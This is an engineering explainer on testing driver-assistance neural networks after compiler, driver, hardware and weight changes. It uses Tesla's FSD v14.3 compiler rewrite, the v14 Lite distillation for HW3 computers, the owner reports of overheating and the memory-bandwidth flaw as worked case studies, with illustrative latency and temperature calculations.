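| New compiler | Accuracy of the trained network, hardware failure rates | Tool assessment, back-to-back test, latency, power and heat |
| New driver, same engine file | Accuracy of the trained network, confidence in the compiler | Bit-for-bit comparison, latency under full load, fault handling |
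| Substitute memory part | Accuracy of the trained network, confidence in the compiler | Bit-for-bit comparison, latency, memory error rate, hot and cold tests |
| New chip generation | Accuracy of the trained network, recorded drives, limits | Everything that depends on the target computer |

New weights change every output but usually not the amount of arithmetic, so latency should stay about the same. The team still needs to check it, because they have to build a new inference engine and the compiler may choose different routines. The share of bit flips that are dangerous can also change, as can the normal range of activations, which some fault checks rely on.

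A new GPU driver, the software that controls the GPU, is easier to test than a compiler change. If the engine file is the same and its arithmetic is repeatable, the outputs should match bit for bit, and even one changed bit needs an explanation. A short comparison is therefore far more informative than after a compiler change, where small differences are normal. If the driver requires a new version of TensorRT and therefore a new engine, the team has to treat the update as a compiler change.

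A substitute memory part can be slower, tolerate less heat or suffer more bit flips than the original. A purchasing department may still regard it as equivalent, because it should also leave every bit of the output unchanged. In the earlier example of network weights in memory, 9.6 FIT of dangerous bit flips escaped detection. A part with twice the bit-flip rate would raise this to 19.2 FIT, above the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT.

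Few of the test results from the old target computer still apply after a move to a new chip generation. Moving from Orin to Thor, for example, changes the GPU architecture, the CPU cores and the major version of DriveOS, and removes the deep learning accelerator.

Small losses can also add up over many updates. If each of ten successive releases misses 0.1% of the objects that the previous one found, the tenth could miss almost 1% of the objects the original found, even though each comparison looked harmless. A team should therefore compare each release with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor.

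### Tesla's compiler rewrite

In April 2026, Tesla released version 14.3 of FSD (Supervised), its driver-assistance system, for cars with its newer Hardware 4 computer. According to the release notes, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, Tesla rewrote the AI compiler and runtime from scratch using MLIR, an open-source toolkit for building compilers. Tesla credits the rewrite with a 20% faster reaction time.

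If the car took 200 ms to react before (an assumed figure), it would now react 40 ms sooner. At 30 m/s it travels 1.2 m in that time, enough to make the difference between hitting an obstacle at 16 km/h and stopping just short of it.

Tesla's reported gain is hard to check. Tesla didn't name the earlier version it used for comparison, and no outside test was available at the release, according to EVXL's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) v14.3 Arrives With a Rewritten AI Compiler* (2026). Chris Lattner, who created MLIR and briefly led Tesla's Autopilot software in 2017, welcomed the change. His opinion makes the gain more plausible, but he didn't report any measurements.

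The same release brought a new vision encoder, the part of the network that interprets the images, and changes to its training. It also changed how the system handles temporary degradations, so that the car recovers without the driver more often. Because the weights, compiler, runtime and fault response all changed together, comparing the old and new releases on the road can't show which change caused a difference.

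Tesla could separate the effects internally by building the old network with the new compiler and comparing it with the old build. Any disagreement would come from the compiler or runtime. It could then test the new network using only the new compiler. Tesla may well have done this and much more, but the release notes give no details of its compiler testing, such as the number of replayed drives, the disagreements it found or the temperatures it covered.

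A compiler written from scratch also has no service record. Years of driving with the old compiler add little to an argument based on successful use, although the recorded drives and test scenes are still valuable. According to Tesla's notes, the new compiler also speeds up work on new models. If that leads to more frequent releases, Tesla will need to repeat the back-to-back test more often, which is practical only if most of it is automated.

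### Monitoring the fleet

Testing before sale can't demonstrate the lowest failure rates. Sharma, Tideman and colleagues, in *Nvidia Halos Safety Evaluation Framework Tech Brief*, write that automated cars must demonstrate about one failure in 10 million to 100 million hours of driving. By the same 3/n rule, demonstrating even one failure in 10 million hours takes 30 million hours without a failure. A hundred test cars driving day and night would need 34 years to cover that, while a hundred thousand customers' cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need 300 days.

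The brief therefore combines road tests, simulation and monitoring of production cars. In October 2026, NVIDIA presented Halos SAFE, which uses shared scenarios and performance targets to link these methods with hardware-in-the-loop tests (Potter, *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*).

The most useful data about the car's computer take up little space. Each car can report its highest chip temperature, its lowest clock speed, the number of frames in each latency band and the longest run of late frames. It can also report counts of corrected memory errors, failed self-tests and unexpected restarts. If cars in one region report higher temperatures than the climate chamber covered, the carmaker knows that its heat tests no longer match real use. If one car corrects a hundred times as many memory errors as the others, it probably has a failing part, which a workshop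 can replace before an error goes uncorrected.

These figures don't show when the deployed model misses a pedestrian while running on time and at a normal temperature. To find such misses, cars can save short clips with the object lists they produced, and engineers can run the clips through the original network in the data centre and compare the results. This amounts to a back-to-back test with the car's actual cooling and ageing chip. Some clips should come from random moments, because clips saved only after hard braking leave out pedestrians whom both the car and the driver overlooked.

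A carmaker can release an update to a small group of customers first, because customers bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. If 10,000 cars are each driven for an hour a day, one day without a serious failure shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 3,300 hours. That is enough to catch a mistake that causes frequent failures, but not one that causes rare failures. The carmaker also has to count the cars that stop sending data, since their computers may have failed completely.

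## Tesla's Hardware 3 computer as a test case

About four million Teslas run their driver-assistance networks on a computer called Hardware 3 (HW3). Tesla has used HW3 since 2019 while repeatedly replacing its software, so the computer's history bears on all five premises. Most of the evidence on HW3 comes from car owners, news sites and remarks by Tesla's managers, so it is weaker than the evidence on recalls 22V-296 and 25V-002, for which Tesla had to file dates and failure counts.

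### The promise and the admission

Tesla built HW3 into the Model S, X, 3 and Y from 2019. Its successor, AI4 (also called Hardware 4), began to replace it in 2023, although the German factory kept installing HW3 until spring 2024, according to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026). Tesla told buyers that every car had "all the hardware needed for full self-driving", according to Electrek (2026), and charged up to $15,000 for the Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. Buyers took the claim to mean that the car would eventually drive with nobody watching the road. Tesla had already promised the same for the previous computer, and Electrek (2025) reports that Tesla replaced it with HW3 when it proved too weak.

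HW3 has 8 GB of memory and a published memory bandwidth of 68 GB/s per chip. AI4 has 16 GB. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, AI4's memory has a 128-bit connection that carries 14 gigabits per second on each line:

128 × 14 ÷ 8 = 224 GB/s

In January 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that HW3 was not powerful enough for unsupervised driving and that Tesla would offer replacements. That October, the chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, partly took this back, saying, "We've not completely given up on hardware 3." Stumpf, in *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers*, quotes Musk as saying on an earnings call in April 2026 that HW3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD".

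Musk gave memory bandwidth as the reason. HW3 has 12.5% of AI4's bandwidth according to Electrek's report on the call, but 30% according to the published figures. Musk offered an explanation for the gap in December.

### Distilling a network for an older computer

HW3 cars had been running version 12.6 of FSD since early 2025, while AI4 cars moved on to version 14. To bring the newer driving behaviour to HW3, Tesla used distillation, which trains a student network, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a teacher network.

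In ordinary training, a picture of a pedestrian comes with the label "pedestrian", whereas in distillation it comes with the teacher's scores, such as 0.80 for pedestrian, 0.15 for cyclist and 0.05 for everything else. The student also learns from these scores that this person looks somewhat like a cyclist. If the networks output a driving path, training adjusts the student's weights to bring its path closer to the teacher's. For example, if the teacher passes a parked car with 1.2 m to spare and the student with 0.9 m, training reduces the 0.3 m difference. The teacher can process any recorded drive, so nobody has to label the recordings by hand.

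A student model usually can't copy everything its teacher does. Training typically minimises the average difference from the teacher, so common scenes have the most influence and the student may match the teacher poorly on rare ones. It also tends to copy the teacher's mistakes.

The result was FSD v14 Lite. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI software, wrote that it "distills the driving behavior from AI4's v14 series" into both the cameras and the computer of HW3 cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 ‘Lite’ rollout to HW3 cars*. The student network therefore had to work with different camera images and a weaker computer. Tesla's release notes describe the method only in general terms and don't give the size of either network.

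Tesla sent v14 Lite to a first group of drivers on June 29, 2026 and released it widely on July 21. The update added parking and reversing and, according to the release notes, reduced false slowdowns and improved responses to pedestrians. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla releases FSD V14 Lite for Hardware 3 vehicles*, describes the features as close to those of AI4 cars and the early reviews as positive. However, cars with the same features can differ in how often they fail to detect a cyclist. V14 Lite still requires the driver to watch the road.

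### Overheating reports in August 2026

Within days of installing the update, some owners reported that their driving computers were overheating, and the reports multiplied over the two weeks after the wide release. Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite tied to rising HW3 computer failures, owners report* describes an alert that appears when the computer's board exceeds 90 °C. FSD then returns control to the driver and stays unavailable until the computer cools. Several owners measured 96 °C, and Stumpf mentions readings of up to 102 °C. Some owners wrote that their computer had shut down completely and that Tesla's service centres said it needed replacing.

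These reports come from owners. Four contacted Electrek directly and others posted online, while many owners of similar cars reported no problems. Tesla had not confirmed any link between the software and the failures, and didn't answer Stumpf's questions.

Electrek suggests that the new network puts a heavier load on the computer, which would produce more heat. The reports followed the update within days, which is consistent with this explanation. But no published measurement compares the computer's power draw under the old and new software, and a larger network wouldn't necessarily increase it much. If the old network already kept the memory busy all the time, a larger one would mainly take longer to process each frame.

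The other explanation is ageing cooling systems. The alert predates v14 Lite by years, and mechanics usually trace it to low coolant, trapped air or a clogged radiator. The oldest HW3 cars are seven years old. Ageing would explain why many cars with the same software stay cool. It doesn't explain why so many reports came within two weeks, since cooling systems deteriorate over years. But the wide release also fell in the hottest part of the northern summer, and owners who had read about overheating were probably more likely to check their cars' temperatures.

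Both explanations can be true of the same car. Suppose the coolant is at 65 °C, the old software draws 40 W and the new software draws 46 W. With the formula from the section on heat, the temperatures would be:

| | Old software, 40 W | New software, 46 W |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cooling system, 0.5 °C/W | 85 °C | 88 °C |
| Partly clogged, 0.6 °C/W | 89 °C | 93 °C |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show how an update could trigger the alert only in cars with worn cooling systems. The owner of such a car would blame the update, though a mechanic inspecting the car would find a clogged radiator.

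The computer failures are harder to interpret, because some computers would fail in any two-week period even without an update. WinFuture cites an estimate that about 300,000 HW3 owners bought the FSD package. At an assumed failure rate of 1% a year, about 115 of their computers would fail in an average two weeks. A handful of failures soon after an update therefore doesn't show that the failure rate rose.

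Tesla could probably settle the question with its own data, because it released the software in stages and for several weeks only some HW3 cars had v14 Lite. It could compare computer temperatures in cars with and without the software, matching them by age and outside temperature, to separate the software's effect from the effects of weather and worn cooling.

Later in August, Electrek reported that Tesla had released version 14.1 Lite partly to address the overheating, but it didn't quote Tesla on this. If the report is right, Tesla thought software could lower the temperature, but that wouldn't prove that v14 Lite had caused the problem. Tesla also used a software update to deal with inadequate cooling in recall 22V-296.

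### The memory-bandwidth flaw

On its October earnings call, Tesla skipped one of the top five shareholder questions, which was about HW3 upgrades (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). At the shareholder meeting in Texas on December 3, an owner asked Musk directly about HW3's low memory bandwidth.

Musk answered that HW3 has only about one eighth of AI4's effective memory bandwidth, although Tesla had intended one third. He blamed circuitry in the chip's network controller, which Tesla had licensed from another company, and called it something like a hardware defect. The controller presumably directs data between the memory and the chip's processors. According to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), a Chinese news report, Musk did not name the supplier or say when Tesla discovered the problem.

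The accounts of this statement come from specialist news sites, and WinFuture relies on Electrek for Musk's words. Schock (2026) notes in *Tesla HW3* that no independent source had confirmed the bandwidth figures. The statement is consistent with the earlier record, since one third is close to the 30% in the published specifications. In June, Musk had also put HW3's effective bandwidth at about 15% of AI4's.

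Electrek calculated what the flaw would mean in absolute terms:

224 GB/s ÷ 8 = 28 GB/s

This is about 41% of the published 68 GB/s. Suppose a network has to move 1 GB between memory and processors for every frame (an assumed figure, since Tesla doesn't publish the real one). If memory is the bottleneck, the transfer sets the minimum time per frame:

1 GB ÷ 68 GB/s ≈ 15 ms

1 GB ÷ 28 GB/s ≈ 36 ms

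A camera that takes 30 images a second delivers a new one every 33 ms. At 15 ms per frame, the computer would have time left for other networks, but at 36 ms it would have to skip about 7% of the images. At 30 m/s, the car would also travel 0.6 m farther during the extra 21 ms. In the earlier example of a car with no margin, that is enough to turn a stop just short of an obstacle into a collision at about 11 km/h.

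The result depends on what Musk meant by "effective". Chips rarely reach their rated bandwidth, and the 28 GB/s comes from AI4's rating, not from a measurement:

| Assumption about HW3's bandwidth | GB/s | Time to move 1 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 68 | 15 ms |
| 15% of AI4's rating | 34 | 30 ms |
| One eighth of AI4's rating | 28 | 36 ms |
| One eighth of AI4's bandwidth, if AI4 reaches 80% of its rating | 22 | 45 ms |

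The penalty is smaller for layers whose speed depends mainly on arithmetic.

An engineer who relied on the specification would have underestimated the transfer time by a factor of about 2.4. The flaw doesn't affect the number of arithmetic units or the clock frequency, so the engineer couldn't have detected it from the TOPS rating either, but could have by timing a network on the chip. Tesla's engineers must have run their networks on HW3 before each release, so they probably noticed early that the chip was slower than its specification, even if they didn't know why.

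Engineers can make a network small enough for the bandwidth they measure, so the flaw doesn't mean that the networks in four million cars have been producing late outputs since 2019. At 28 GB/s, the computer could transfer only about 0.4 GB per frame in the original 15 ms. The network would therefore need fewer weights, fewer bits per weight or smaller images, any of which could make it less accurate.

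HW3 probably would not have achieved unsupervised driving even without the flaw. AI4 has the full 224 GB/s of bandwidth and twice the memory, yet WinFuture notes that customers' AI4 cars still need a supervising driver. Without the flaw, HW3 would have had 68 GB/s, less than a third of AI4's bandwidth.

### The record on each premise

Testing the first premise, that the deployed model produces the same outputs, requires two comparisons for v14 Lite. An ordinary back-to-back test compares the trained student with the version that runs in the car. The student also needs to be compared with its teacher on AI4, because distillation produces a new network with its own weights, so good test results for version 14 on AI4 don't carry over to HW3. Tesla's release notes list improvements but give no measured differences for either comparison.

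A video from August shows why both would be useful. Electrek's *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* describes an HW3 car running version 14.1 Lite on a wet, foggy road. The car drove over a log at 32 mph (about 14 m/s), and neither the software nor the driver braked. The teacher model might have missed the log too, or the student model might not have learned to detect it from the teacher. The conversion to HW3 could also have lost the detection, or the detection could have come too late.

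If Tesla has the camera recordings, it could run them through all three networks. If the teacher brakes and the trained student doesn't, the problem is in the distillation or the difference in cameras. If the trained student brakes and the deployed version doesn't, the problem is in the conversion or the computer. The video alone isn't enough to identify the cause, and one incident doesn't show how often HW3 cars miss such objects.

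Whether the network's outputs arrive in time is also unknown. Owners of cars running v14 Lite complained of hesitation and stuttering brakes, which Electrek attributes to the computer's limits. Late outputs could cause this behaviour, but so could a network whose confidence in an object repeatedly crosses the detection threshold. Distinguishing these causes would require latency figures for individual frames, including the slowest, measured with all the car's software running.

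The evidence on heat is clearer. Tesla's software disables FSD when the board exceeds 90 °C, so FSD isn't available at every temperature these computers reach. If the chip throttles below 90 °C, its outputs could also arrive late before the driver is told to take over, but the published reports don't include clock speeds. They also don't show how many cars are affected. Owners describe a sudden demand to take over, although heat usually builds up gradually.

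The HW3 case provides little evidence about undetected hardware faults. A shutdown is a detected fault, and owners would be unlikely to notice a bit flip that removed a pedestrian for one frame. The bandwidth flaw is systematic and, as Musk described it, slows data without corrupting it.

HW3 is most instructive about the fifth premise, that the evidence remains valid after a change. The computer stayed the same when v14 Lite replaced version 12.6, but the network's weights and workload changed, so Tesla couldn't rely on its old results for accuracy, latency or heat. Tesla may have repeated all those tests. If so, the overheating reports raise the question of whether the heat tests included computers with several years of dust and wear in their cooling systems, like those in the cars that received the update.

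Replacing HW3 with a newer computer would require even more testing. In April, Musk talked about small factories for such upgrades. In December, he instead offered owners who had bought FSD a discount on a new car and the transfer of their software to it, but gave no amount or date. Many HW3 cars will therefore probably keep their computers for years, and each update will need testing on aging hardware.
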